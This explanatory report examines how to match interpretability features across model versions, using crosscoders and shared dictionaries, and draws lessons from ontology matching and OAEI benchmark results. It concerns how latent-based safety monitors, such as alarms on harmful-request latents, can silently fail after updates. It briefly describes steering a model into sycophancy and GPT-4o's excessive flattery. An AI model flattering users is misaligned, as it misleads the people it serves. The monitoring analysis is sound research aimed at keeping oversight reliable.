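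"Exclusive" here describes a direction rather than knowledge, so Llama may well represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions in some other way. Most of the exclusive latents corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, and some findings depended on the training run. The five runs varied in seed and in the size of the exclusive parts. The broad Communist Party latent appeared in all five, and the American one appeared in four. Narrower latents, such as one for Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three.

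Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the method, for a general audience, to programs that show software developers which lines of code have changed. It describes the crosscoder as a screening tool that flags thousands of candidates, few of which may matter, and says that nobody at the company has yet applied it to frontier models. It also proposes comparing a model with its own update, and suggests this might have caught the excessive flattery that appeared in GPT-4o in April 2025. That use is less certain than the results above, because Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble isolating exclusive features in preliminary experiments comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

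The worst error also depends on whether the goal is to find new behaviour or to keep an old alarm working. An auditor looking for new behaviour can discard a shared feature that the tool wrongly flags as new. A lab moving an alarm between versions is harmed more by the opposite mistake, when the crosscoder matches two different features as one. Anthropic illustrates such a false match with a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". The crosscoder's dedicated parts reduce the pressure to force these matches, but they don't show that a latent in the shared part represents the same feature in both versions.

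Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the shared part of the dictionary by using it to translate directions from Llama to Qwen. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder, and picked the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged those latents' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made it sycophantic in much the same way. No single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction, so the translation did not depend on one latent for sycophancy. A lab might translate a probe's direction in a similar way, but a direction that changes behaviour when added does not necessarily detect that behaviour.

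### One dictionary for 32 checkpoints

*Learning to Read Out* extends the idea to 32 checkpoints, using the matrix that turns a model's last activation into predictions. Each vocabulary token has a row in this matrix, so the dictionary can be trained on the weights without running the model on any text. Each latent has one strength per vocabulary token and a separate direction for each checkpoint. A latent can switch off at checkpoints where its contribution is too small.

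For Pythia-160M, this shared dictionary reconstructed the rows about as well as separate SAEs with the same number of latents. It explained 78% of the variation, compared with 73% to 82% for the separate SAEs, and used about 204 latents per row instead of 925 to 1,150. It had 403 million parameters, the same as the 32 separate SAEs combined.

The dictionary also reconstructed eight checkpoints of Pythia-160M that were left out of its training almost as well as those included. For each one, the researchers averaged the encoder and decoder weights of the two neighbouring checkpoints. All eight fell between checkpoints the dictionary already covered, so the test does not show whether this works for a lab's next version, which would come after the last one.

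Whether a feature seems to last depends heavily on how the dictionary is set up. In Pythia-1B, 24% of latents were strong early in the model's training and then faded. When the researchers trained another dictionary for the same model without the earliest checkpoints, the share fell to 0.02%. When they instead kept the original dictionary and left those checkpoints out of the analysis, the share was still 25%, so the drop came from training the dictionary on different checkpoints. Changing the sparsity setting had a similarly large effect. Among Pythia-160M dictionaries of the same size, the share of latents that persisted throughout the model's training ranged from under 1% to 83%.

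Repeating a run with a new seed wouldn't have revealed this problem, because dictionaries with the same settings agreed to within about one percentage point. The timing of the largest changes was more robust, falling in the same early period in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries. A lab could therefore put some trust in a shared dictionary for identifying when a model changed most, but should be wary of using it to determine which features survived.

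### Reading the new version on its own

An ordinary crosscoder is awkward to use as an alarm because its latents' strengths depend on both versions, so the lab would have to keep running the old model on every request. The old model could also set off the alarm by itself. Suppose the harm latent in the first example has encoder weights (0.5, 0) for the old version and (0, 0.5) for the new one. The harmful request has activations (3, 1) in the old version and (−1, 3) in the new one, so each version contributes 1.5 to the latent's strength. If an update removes the harm feature and the new activation becomes (−1, 0), the latent still has a strength of 1.5 from the old version. With a threshold of 1, the alarm would still go off, and the lab would wrongly conclude that the new version still has the feature.

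Computing latent strengths from each version alone tests whether they still agree. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on dictionaries shared by four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. In SPARC, an earlier method, all the models' activations jointly determine which latents fire. SPARC explained 73% of the variation on average with joint selection, but 61% when each model's activations selected the latents alone. For Gemma, the figure fell from 63% to 25%. Latent strengths also correlated better across models in SPARC than in SharedSAE under joint selection, but the order reversed when each model's activations were used alone, because some of the apparent agreement came from making the models use the same latents.

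SharedSAE reduces this problem by using only one randomly chosen model to select the latents in half of the training steps. The dictionary can then be applied to each model on its own, where it explains 80% of the variation, compared with 83% for a separate SAE per model. The correlation in latent strength across models was 1.8 times as high as for separately trained SAEs that the researchers matched afterwards.

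Versions can also be added to a shared dictionary one at a time. With ordinary crosscoders, a lab that has compared versions 1 and 2 must train a new crosscoder to include version 3, then match its latents to the old one's, which is the problem the lab wanted to avoid. Ognev and colleagues instead keep the existing dictionary fixed and train only an encoder and a decoder for the new model, so every latent keeps its number and description. The reconstruction is nearly as good as a separate SAE's, including for post-trained models.

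The fixed number still doesn't prove that the feature is the same. Training teaches the new encoder to select the latents that the original models select, so agreement on ordinary text partly results from that training. If that text contains few requests for help with weapons, the agreement doesn't show that the weapons latent will fire when it should. The lab has to run such requests through the new version alone and count how many activate the latent.

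## How does ontology matching work, and how well does it do?

Experts have matched some pairs of ontologies by hand, which gives researchers an answer key they lack for features inside a model. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has used such pairs to test matching programs since 2004.

In one of the oldest tests of ontology matching, a program has to work out which concepts in an ontology of mouse anatomy correspond to which concepts in one of human anatomy. The Adult Mouse Anatomy has 2,744 concepts, and the human anatomy part of the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus has 3,304. Dragisic, Ivanova and colleagues (2017) explain in *Experiences from the anatomy track in the ontology alignment evaluation initiative* that different teams built the two for different purposes. The mouse ontology is fairly flat, with about a third of its concepts directly under the top level,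 while the human one has a much deeper hierarchy.

### Correspondences and scores

A correspondence has four parts:

(entity 1, entity 2, relation, confidence)

For example, "eyelid tarsus" in the mouse ontology and "Tarsal_Plate" in the human one are names for the same stiff tissue in the eyelid, so a program might output (eyelid tarsus, Tarsal_Plate, =, 0.9). An entity is usually a concept, but can also be a property, such as "part of", or an individual item. The relation is usually equivalence, but can also be "broader than" or "narrower than". The program assigns the confidence, a score from 0 to 1.

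Suppose the experts' answer key has 10 correspondences, and a program proposes 8, of which 6 are in the key. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, the share of its proposals that are right. Its recall is 6/10 = 0.6, the share of the key that it found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Here F1 is about 0.67. The formula penalises a large gap between the two scores, so a program with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 gets only 0.18.

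Many correspondences are easy to find because the names differ only in formatting, as with "femoral artery" and "Femoral_Artery". In the anatomy answer key, this is true of 946 of the 1,516 correspondences, so the organisers also report recall on the remaining 570. Suppose 6 of the 10 correspondences in the example have matching names. If the program found 5 of those and 1 of the other 4, its recall on differing names is only 0.25.

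### From nine million pairs to one mapping

The two anatomy ontologies have about nine million possible pairs of concepts. Most programs start by comparing names. They convert the names to a standard format, then look for exact matches or measure how similar the names are, for instance by the share of words in common. "Leg bone" and "lower leg bone" share two of their three distinct words, which gives a score of 0.67. "Eyelid tarsus" and "Tarsal plate" have no word in common, so a program needs a list of synonyms to connect them. The list can come from the ontologies themselves or from an outside source such as UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies.

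Neighbours in the hierarchy help when names are ambiguous. "Tarsus" can mean part of the eyelid or a group of bones in the foot, but a concept filed under "eyelid" is unlikely to match one filed under "foot". Neighbours help less when the hierarchies differ, as they do in the anatomy test.

A third source of evidence is shared instances, the items filed under both concepts. If 40 museum records carry one concept, 50 carry another and 30 of these carry both, the overlap is 30 out of 60 distinct records, or 0.5. This comparison requires data that people have labelled with both ontologies.

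The program then combines the scores, often as a weighted sum. With a weight of 0.6 on names and 0.4 on neighbours, a pair that scores 0.67 on names and 1 on neighbours gets about 0.80 overall. The program drops pairs below a threshold, but a concept may still have several candidates, so many programs allow each concept only one partner.

*Open Ontologies* (Rovai, 2026) measured the effect of this last rule, which keeps only the highest-scoring partner for each concept, on the anatomy test. Without the rule, the program proposed 1,590 correspondences, with precision 0.711 and F1 0.728. With it, the program proposed about 1,150, and precision rose to 0.96 and F1 to 0.83, while recall fell by only about 0.015. Changing the weights on names and structure made almost no difference, because most of these concepts have no structural data to compare, so the program falls back on names. The weights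 may matter more for ontologies with more structural data. The threshold mattered a lot. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 raised recall from 0.73 to 0.81 but cut precision from 0.96 to 0.64.

### Removing contradictions

A program can use the logical statements in two ontologies to find errors in a mapping between them. Suppose the mouse ontology lists the stapes as a bone, and the human ontology lists the stapedius as a muscle and states that nothing is both a bone and a muscle. A program that relies on spelling wrongly equates "stapes" with "stapedius" and correctly equates the two concepts called "bone". A stapes would then have to be both a bone and a muscle, so nothing could be a stapes. A mapping that makes any concept impossible in this way is called incoherent.

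To repair the mapping, the program removes one of the correspondences that cause the contradiction, typically the one with the lowest confidence. If the "bone" match has a confidence of 1 and the "stapes" match 0.8, it removes the "stapes" match. The program can only detect matches that contradict something stated in the ontologies. It would miss this wrong match if the human ontology did not state that bones and muscles are separate. The human anatomy ontology gained 17 statements of this kind in 2010.

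A stricter check, called conservativity, looks for new relations that a mapping creates within one of the original ontologies. Suppose one ontology lists session chairs and speakers separately, and a mapping equates both with "presenter" in another ontology. The mapping then implies that every session chair is a speaker, which the first ontology never stated. OAEI (2025) found that this was one of the most common violations in tests on ontologies about organising conferences. Another common violation linked records of attendance to cities, which is clearly wrong. A third implied that invited speakers are conference participants, which is reasonable and may just be missing from the original ontology. Since some violations are harmless, a violation is a reason to recheck a correspondence but not enough to reject it.

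### LogMap: names first, then logic

LogMap, which has taken part in OAEI's tests since 2011, proposes correspondences mainly from names, then uses structure and logic to repair the result. It matches the two anatomy ontologies in about eight seconds. LogMapLt, a light version, uses only some of LogMap's components. It finds 29% of the correspondences in which the names differ, compared with LogMap's 60%, and its mapping is incoherent.

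LogMap can also have a person check doubtful correspondences, including those that cause contradictions. Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, used the answer key to simulate this person. On the anatomy test, LogMap made 388 requests covering 1,164 correspondences. Its precision rose from 0.916 to 0.988, but recall stayed at 0.846 because LogMap uses the answers only to filter candidates it already has. When the simulated person got 20% of the answers wrong, F1 was 0.881, almost the same as with no help (0.880). At 30%, F1 was slightly lower than with no help.

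### Agent-OM: a language model as the judge

Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2024), in *Agent-OM*, use a language model to interpret concepts and judge matches. Their main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their worked example, the program looks for a partner for "ProgramCommitteeChair" in another ontology about conferences:

1. It collects three texts about the concept. These are the name split into words, a description written by the language model, and a sentence about the hierarchy ("The class 'ProgramCommitteeChair' is a subclass of 'ProgramCommitteeMember'").
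2. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers. The program does the same for every concept in both ontologies.
3. For each of the three texts, the program retrieves up to three concepts from the other ontology with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90.
4. It scores each candidate by adding up 1/rank over the three lists, so first place in a list is worth 1 and second place 0.5. "Chair_PC" and "Member_PC" tie at 1, because the sentence about the hierarchy is closest to the one for "Member_PC".
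5. It asks the language model whether each candidate is equivalent, starting with the highest-ranked, and stops at the first yes. The model accepts "Chair_PC".
6. It repeats the search starting from "Chair_PC". It keeps the correspondence only if this search leads back to "ProgramCommitteeChair".

Without the retrieval steps, the program would have to query the language model about all nine million pairs in the anatomy test.

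In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2026), the language model checks only the correspondences that are highly uncertain. The paper reports that this approach ranked in the top two overall on OAEI's 2025 biomedical track. On the anatomy test, LogMapLLM, a version of LogMap that uses a language model, had higher precision than LogMap (0.964 compared with 0.917) and about the same recall.

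### Results on the anatomy test

Twenty programs took part in the 2025 campaign, some of them versions of the same program, and the anatomy track had 11 entries. The table shows seven of those entries and the organisers' baseline, which standardises the format of names and then matches only identical ones.

| Program | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall where names differ | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
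| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.82 | No |
| Agent-OM | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.70 | No |
| ALIN | 0.942 | 0.884 | 0.912 | 0.70 | No |
| LogMapLLM | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 | 0.59 | Yes |
| LogMap | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.60 | Yes |
| LogMapLt | 0.962 | 0.728 | 0.828 | 0.29 | No |
| Identical names only | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 | 0 | – |
| LSMatch | 0.952 | 0.634 | 0.761 | 0.04 | No |

The best program, Matcha, uses machine learning. It proposed 1,485 correspondences, of which about 1,412 were in the answer key. It missed about 104, nearly all of them pairs whose names differ. Qiang and colleagues suggest that Matcha may have benefited from an unusually large set of training examples for this task.

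Ten of the 11 entries beat the baseline, but the baseline is already high. Matcha's F1 of 0.941 and its recall of 0.82 on differing names were the same as in 2024 (OAEI, 2025). The best programs of 2007 to 2010 reached an F1 of roughly 0.88, so progress since then has been slow. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that performance has plateaued across the tracks that match concepts. The scores may also be higher than the same programs would get on new ontologies, because the anatomy answer key has been public since 2011 and OAEI's rules let developers tune their programs on public tests.

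Only four of the 11 entries produced coherent mappings, and all four were versions of LogMap.

The OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026) page lists the same two anatomy ontologies again, with results due at the end of September 2026.

### Conferences and biomedicine

Programs do much worse on some other tests. The conference track has seven small ontologies about organising conferences, which make 21 pairs. The biomedical track, Bio-ML, takes its answer keys from UMLS and Mondo, a project that combines disease vocabularies. The table gives F1 for programs that had no training examples from the answer key.

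| Test | Best program | LogMap | Matcha | Agent-OM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.94 (Matcha) | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Conference | 0.65 (ALIN) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Diseases, NCIT and DOID | 0.91 (LogMap-Bio) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Diseases, OMIM and ORDO | 0.72 (LogMap-Bio) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Body parts, SNOMED and FMA | 0.79 (BERTMap) | 0.65 | 0.64 | – |
| Drugs, SNOMED and NCIT | 0.76 (LogMapLLM) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
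| Tumours, SNOMED and NCIT | 0.78 (LogMapLLM) | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

No program is best on every test, and a good result on one test doesn't reliably predict a good result on another. Agent-OM came second on anatomy but scored only 0.21 on tumours. On the conference track, matching identical names gives an F1 of 0.53, and the best program, ALIN, scored only 0.12 higher. ALIN also produced incoherent mappings for 7 of the 21 ontology pairs, while LogMap scored almost as high and produced none.

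Bio-ML also has a version in which programs can learn from 30% of the answer key. This raised the F1 of BioGITOM, a machine-learning program, by between 0.13 and 0.16 on all five tests, for example from 0.755 to 0.918 on NCIT and DOID. The comparison is slightly uneven because the score after training uses only the other 70% of the key. BERTMap, another program that learns, improved clearly on only one of the five tests and got worse on two.

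A separate test gives a program a concept and a short list of candidates, one of which is correct. The score is the average of 1/rank for the correct candidate, so a program that always ranks it first gets 1. On tumour concepts, BERTMap scored 0.954 on this test, but its F1 for the full task was 0.643. Ranking is easier because the right answer is always on the list. In the full task, a program must also search the whole ontology and decide when to propose nothing.

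### When names don't help

The entities in OAEI's pharmacogenomics track have no names, so a program can identify them only by what they are connected to. This makes the track the closest of these tests to matching latents. Each entity represents a relationship between a drug, a genetic factor and an outcome. For example, one links codeine and a variant of the gene CYP2D6 to "no effect", meaning that codeine doesn't have its expected effect on patients with this variant. The full dataset has 50,435 of these entities, and the smallest of the three tasks uses a tenth of them.

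No program matched any of these entities in the set tasks. When the organisers added labels, LogMap produced correspondences, but changing the entities' connections did not change its output. The organisers concluded that LogMap seems to use only labels here. Matcha ran out of memory on all three tasks. In trials with only two entities, it could match them without labels, but its results were erratic. Removing one of the two links between an entity and its parts made the match disappear, but removing both did not.

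Translation causes a similar problem. The Multifarm track translates the conference ontologies into 12 languages and tests programs on matching pairs in different languages, such as a German ontology with a French one. LogMap's recall is 0.10 there, compared with 0.58 on the English originals. The best entry, LSMatch-Multilingual, is designed for matching across languages but reaches only 0.30.

Language models have trouble with opaque codes. In biomedical ontologies, an entity's formal name is often a code, and the readable name is stored separately. Qiang and colleagues found that language models could interpret both MA_0000270 and NCI_C33736 as "liver", although the codes stand for "eyelid tarsus" and "Tarsal_Plate". A program that used the codes might match these two entities correctly for the wrong reason. Agent-OM avoids this by replacing codes with labels or comments, which requires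 the ontology to have them.

### When concepts are not equivalent

Two ontologies often divide the same subject differently, so a concept in one may have no exact equivalent in the other. In 2025, OAEI introduced a track to test this with standards that companies use to classify products. For two of these standards, GPC and UNSPSC, the answer key has 255 equivalent pairs (1.3% of the total), 1,627 pairs in which one category contains the other, and 17,738 pairs that partly overlap.

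The five programs tested had an F1 of 0.3% to 0.6% on this pair. On ETIM and eClass, two standards for which equivalent pairs make up 64% of the key, the four programs that produced a result had an F1 of 31% to 44%. No program averaged above 13% across the five pairs of product standards, even on a more lenient measure that gives credit when two categories share some of their subcategories. OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation* says that most programs have limited support for relations other than equivalence. The exception is MDMapper, which did best on the product standards.

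Sometimes a concept in one ontology corresponds to a combination of several in another. For example, "AcceptedPaper" in one conference ontology might correspond to "a Paper whose decision is Acceptance" in another. In 2025, Matcha was the only program that tried to find such correspondences in the original conference ontologies, and none of those it proposed were correct.

Programs also often ignore properties, such as "written by". On the conference track, LSMatch and MDMapper match no properties at all. On a track that matches data from fan wikis, LogMap and Matcha returned no property matches, while DogMa and TIM had F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.97. The organisers suspect that LogMap and Matcha found none because these wikis declare their properties with a general type instead of the more specific types that ontologies usually use.

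### False friends and unreliable confidence

Two concepts with the same name can mean different things. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) tested a 2021 release of LogMap on IES and HQDM, two ontologies of very general concepts used in defence. LogMap matched IES's "Event" with HQDM's "event", but an event in HQDM is an instantaneous boundary, and the correct match was HQDM's "activity". LogMap's mapping implied that every activity in HQDM is an instantaneous event, so merging the ontologies would have changed the meaning of HQDM. LogMap's built-in repair did not prevent this error. LogMap found only 3 of the 10 correspondences that experts had identified, and none when matching IES with a third ontology, BFO.

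A program's confidence may not help to find such errors. On the conference track, five of the seven programs gave every correspondence a confidence of 1. In a test on terms from the circular economy, the correspondences that Matcha scored highest were all wrong. Removing everything it scored below 0.9 still cut the number of wrong correspondences from 222 to 46 without losing any correct ones. However, the organisers chose this cutoff using the answer key, which a user matching new ontologies wouldn't have.

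### Do language models reject too many matches?

A language model that accepts only clear matches would have high precision and low recall. Agent-OM's results on digital humanities vocabularies fit this pattern, with an average precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.31. LogMap had the opposite pattern, with a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.82.

But Agent-OM discards many candidates before the language model judges them, keeping only those that rank in the top three and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. It then drops any correspondence not found in both directions. Any of these rules could account for the low recall. To separate the causes, a researcher would have to count how many correct pairs reach the language model and how many of those it rejects. Qiang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a current model might judge the same pairs differently.

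### Gaps in the answer keys

Answer keys can also be wrong or incomplete. Dragisic and colleagues cite several works that suggest the anatomy key has missing and incorrect correspondences, but as of 2017 no domain experts had reviewed it since it was last changed in 2011. If 30 of the about 73 Matcha correspondences scored as wrong are right, Matcha's precision is 0.97 instead of 0.95, a difference larger than many of the gaps between the leading programs.

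OAEI's conference track has a version of the key that weights each correspondence by the share of a group of people who agreed with it. Some correspondences had almost no support. But the group saw only correspondences already in the key, so this method can reveal wrong entries but not missing ones.

Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2026) argue in *Crowd-OM* that entries missing from answer keys are a growing problem, because programs based on language models propose more matches that the keys don't contain. Counting all of these as errors makes the programs look worse than they are. *Crowd-OM* proposes letting a crowd vote on the disputed matches, giving more weight to people who do well on pairs with known answers. In the paper's simulations, the weighting helped most when 10% to 60% of the voters were experts. The simulations treated the answer keys as complete, so they don't show how many of the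 disputed matches are correct.

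## Which methods for tracking ontology versions carry over to model features?

Most OAEI tests use pairs of ontologies written by separate groups. A lab that updates a model often has an easier task, because the new version usually descends from the old one. The closest precedent is therefore ontology versioning, in which researchers compare an old and a new release of the same ontology to find what changed. Their programs rely heavily on names and fixed identifiers, which latents mostly lack. Their tests are more useful to a lab, because they show how a tracking method can score well overall and still lose track of the items that changed.

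### Comparing two releases

Ontology versions can't be compared as text files, the way programmers compare code, because two files with different text can contain the same ontology, as Noy and Musen (2002) explain in *PROMPTDIFF*. (SAEs have the same problem, since shuffling the latents changes the file but not the dictionary.) Their program, PromptDiff, has ten matchers that use different kinds of evidence. It keeps feeding each matcher's results into the others until none of them finds anything new.

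Suppose the old release of an ontology has a class "Wine" with the subclasses "Red wine", "White wine" and "Blush wine", and the new release has "Rosé wine" in place of "Blush wine". One matcher pairs classes with identical names. Another can then infer that "Blush wine" became "Rosé wine", because they are the only unmatched subclasses of "Wine", which already has a match. In tests on releases from large projects, PromptDiff identified 96% of the matches.

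*Rule-based Generation of Diff Evolution Mappings between Ontology Versions* (2010) gives two reasons why matching releases of an ontology is easier than matching independent ontologies. Most of the old content usually survives unchanged, and life science concepts typically have accession numbers that identify them unambiguously. A person still checks and corrects the proposed matches.

A lab has these advantages only in part. If it trains a separate SAE for each version, latent numbers can't be used to match latents between versions, and a large share of latents may have no match even when the model hasn't changed. A method like PromptDiff's, which works outwards from secure matches, would have fewer to start from, and an early mistake could spread to neighbouring latents. If the lab inherits or reuses the old dictionary, each latent keeps its number even if its meaning changes. An accession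 number is more trustworthy because curators deliberately assign it to a concept.

*How do Ontology Mappings Change in the Life Sciences?* (2012) points out that when an ontology changes, its existing mappings to other ontologies need adapting too, so it records the differences between successive versions of both the ontologies and the mappings. A lab could keep a similar record for its monitored latents. A latent whose best match changes every time the lab repeats the comparison is a poor basis for an alarm, even if each match looks good on its own.

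### Remain, update, add or delete

Qiang, Taylor and Wang (2026), in *OM4OV*, adapted Agent-OM, the matcher that uses a language model as its judge, to compare releases. The new program, Agent-OV, puts every entity into one of four groups:

- **Remain:** the entity has a match in the other release and hasn't changed.
- **Update:** it has a match, but its name or its place in the ontology has changed.
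- **Add:** it is in the new release and has no match in the old one.
- **Delete:** it is in the old release and has no match in the new one.

In the formal definition, a match counts as "remain" if its confidence is 1 and as "update" otherwise. In practice, the best boundary between the two varied between ontologies, so Agent-OV checks whether the name and description are the same. It therefore usually counts a concept as unchanged if it has moved within the hierarchy but kept its name.

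Studies of model features rarely have an update group. Stecher and colleagues do record when a stable latent starts firing more broadly or more narrowly, but if the correlation between two latents is below the cutoff, they count one death and one birth. Horn and Elliott counted a latent for error handling as gone after fine-tuning, but it might have counted as an update under the versioning scheme.

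No public test existed for this task, so Qiang and colleagues made their own from 11 OAEI ontologies (two on anatomy, seven on conferences and two on materials science):

1. They copy an ontology, so that they have an "old" and a "new" version with the same content.
2. They assign each entity at random to one of the four groups. By default, up to 25% of entities go into the update group.
3. They remove the "add" entities from the old copy and the "delete" entities from the new one.
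4. They replace each "update" entity in the new copy with its equivalent from another ontology, which they look up in an expert answer key. For example, "ProgramCommitteeChair" becomes "Chair_PC". Its parent also changes, from "ProgramCommitteeMember" to "Person".

The assignment in step 2 then provides the answer key for all four groups. The share of updates can fall short of 25%, because step 4 works only for entities with an equivalent in the other ontology.

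### How a high score hides missed updates

For all three subjects, Agent-OV typically scored very close to 100% on unchanged entities and generally well on additions and deletions, but relatively low on updates. The original Agent-OM, which gets one score for all matches, seemed to do surprisingly well. Qiang and colleagues call this score skewed because most of the matches are unchanged entities, which are easy to find.

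For example, suppose 100 entities in the old version have a match in the new one, and 90 of them are unchanged while 10 were updated. A program that finds all 90 unchanged entities and two of the updates has an overall recall of 92%, but its recall on updates is only 20%. It also reports each of the eight missed updates as a deletion and an addition. If the new version dropped 10 other entities, the program reports 18 deletions, eight of them false.

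Lowering the similarity threshold helps with some updates but creates new errors. On the mouse anatomy ontology, the researchers varied the threshold between 0.80 and 1.00, which had no effect on the entities that remained but a large effect on updates. In one of the conference ontologies, "Start_of_conference" counts as deleted at a threshold of 0.90 and as updated to "startDate" at 0.80. Qiang and colleagues consider both answers valid because how similar two concepts have to be depends on the application.

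Some of the program's other errors are also debatable. According to the answer key, "ConferenceEvent" became "Event", but the program chose "AcademicEvent", which is also reasonable for a research conference. The scores therefore somewhat understate the program's ability. The program used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, because the researchers thought the gains from stronger models were too small to justify the cost. A current model might do better on updates.

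They also tested Agent-OV on real releases of Brick Schema, an ontology for buildings, and saw similar problems. The reference answers came from the project's change logs, some of which contradicted the ontology itself. A lab's release notes would be a worse reference for tracking model features, because they describe what a model can do and not which internal features changed.

### A third ontology as a bridge

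Qiang and colleagues find more updates by using cross-references, which are mappings to a third ontology. Suppose an old release has "eyelid tarsus", the new one has "tarsus of the lid", and experts have matched both to "Tarsal_Plate" in a human anatomy ontology. The two must match each other, so the program doesn't have to compare them. It also skips entities that have a counterpart in the third ontology but none in the other release, and searches only the rest.

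This clearly improved the detection of updates, mainly by raising recall. It also made the detection of additions and deletions slightly more accurate, and the results depended less on the threshold. However, the test may favour the method, because the updated names came from a second ontology and its answer key, and a cross-reference to that ontology may already contain many of the answers. The researchers could not test the method on Brick Schema, because its mappings to other ontologies cover few entities and don't specify releases. An incomplete cross-reference could also cause errors. If the experts matched the old concept but overlooked the new one, the program counts the old concept as deleted without searching further.

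A lab could use a fixed collection of labelled texts to match features between model versions. It would record which topics each old and new latent fires on, then pair latents with the same topics. The anchors that Bakker and Louizos use to move probes between models have a similar role, although they describe whole activations rather than single latents.

The bridge is weaker for features because similarity, unlike equivalence, is not transitive. If an old latent and a new one each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the same reference pattern, each is about 37° away from it, so the two can be up to 74° apart, a similarity of 0.28. A lab could use the bridge to find candidate matches, but it would have to compare the two latents directly before accepting one.

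### Name, definition and instances

A concept's meaning can change while its name stays the same. In machine learning, "concept drift" usually means that the statistical properties of what a model predicts change over time (*Release Early, Release Often*, 2015), but ontology researchers use the term for changes in a concept's meaning. *Concept drift and how to identify it* divides this meaning into a label (the name), an intension (the definition or set of properties) and an extension (the set of things the concept applies to).

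For a latent, the label corresponds to its description and the extension to the texts on which it fires. The intension has no exact counterpart, but two candidates are the encoder's rule for when the latent fires and the latent's effect on the output. This comparison is an inference, but it helps describe a case that a single similarity score would not show. Suppose a lab looks for its old explosives latent in a new dictionary. One new latent has the same description, another fires on nearly the same texts, and a third has the same effect on refusals. *Concept drift and how to identify it* calls this a split, because the parts of the old concept's meaning have ended up in different new concepts. In SAEs, "splitting" instead means that several narrower latents replace a broad one. For an alarm, the lab would want the latent that fires on the same texts.

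The paper describes two ways to follow concepts over time. If researchers know which concepts correspond across releases, they can measure how far each concept's label, intension and extension have shifted. A lab with an inherited dictionary is in a similar position. If researchers don't know the correspondence, they treat each concept as belonging to one moment and link it to the most similar concept at the next. A lab that trains separate SAEs is in this position.

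An earlier draft of *OM4OV* by Qiang and Taylor (2025) has an example in which a name stays the same but its meaning changes. An old conference ontology uses "hasAuthor" for a paper's author and "writtenBy" for a review's author. The new version uses "writtenBy" for a paper's author and "isWrittenBy" for a review's author. The program matched the old "writtenBy" to the new one with a confidence of 1 and reported no change. Software that looked up reviewers under "writtenBy" would now get paper authors. An alarm on latent 4,817 can fail in the same way if the latent keeps its number but starts to fire on something else.

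When a lab links each latent to the most similar one in the next version, small changes can add up. If the cosine similarity is 0.9 at every step, each latent is about 26° from the previous one. After three updates, the latest latent may be 78° from the original, a similarity of about 0.22. A lab should therefore compare a monitored latent with its counterpart in the version where the lab validated the alarm, as well as with the one in the previous version.

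### What carries over, part by part

The parallels in the first two columns of this table are inferences, not published findings. The last column names researchers who have used each method on features.

| In ontology matching | Counterpart in a model | How well it carries over | Used on features by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and synonyms | Automatic descriptions | Only for finding candidates | – |
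| Shared instances | Texts on which both latents fire | Well | Suvorikova and colleagues, Stecher and colleagues |
| Hierarchy | Which latents fire together, and whose firing contains whose | Partly | Stecher and colleagues, but not for matching |
| Logical contradictions | None, though removal tests do part of the job | Partly | Li |
| One partner per concept | One-to-one assignment of latents | Only where latents don't split or merge | Paulo and Belrose, Stecher and colleagues |
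| Expert answer keys | None for real models | Only through artificial tests | Choi and colleagues, Jiralerspong and Bricken |

Ontology matching relies mostly on names. The people who build an ontology choose its names to convey what the concepts mean, whereas a language model writes a latent's description afterwards and might describe the same latent in different words on a second attempt. Suvorikova and colleagues mention agreement between descriptions as one notion of similarity but leave it out of their framework. Programs built around names can do very badly without them, as the failures on OAEI's pharmacogenomics track show.

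Agent-OM's search in both directions could still be useful. A lab could retrieve candidate latents by their descriptions, judge them by their firing patterns, and then search back from the best one to the old latents. This second search would reject some matches between a narrow old latent and a broad new one whose best match is a different old latent.

Comparing **instances** works better for features than for ontologies. Ontology researchers need records that people have filed under both ontologies, and these are often scarce. A lab comparing features can produce as many instances as it likes by running both model versions on the same texts. It can also measure how strongly each latent fires, whereas a museum record is either filed under a concept or not. The texts have to suit the purpose, however. Suvorikova and colleagues point out that the same two dictionaries can divide their activity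 differently depending on the kind of text, and they calculate a separate comparison for each kind. For example, two latents might agree closely on news articles but differ on requests about chemistry.

**Structure** in an ontology comes from explicit statements, such as that a femur is a bone. Stecher and colleagues infer a similar structure from how often latents fire on the same tokens. Suppose latent *u* fires on 100 tokens, latent *v* fires on 40, and both fire on 36. Then *u* fires on 36/40, or 90%, of the tokens where *v* fires, which suggests that *v* is a narrower version of *u*. They draw a link from *u* to *v* if *v* is in a later layer, this share is above a cutoff, and the two fire together more than twice as often as expected by chance. The link must also appear in at least 80% of random resamples of the data.

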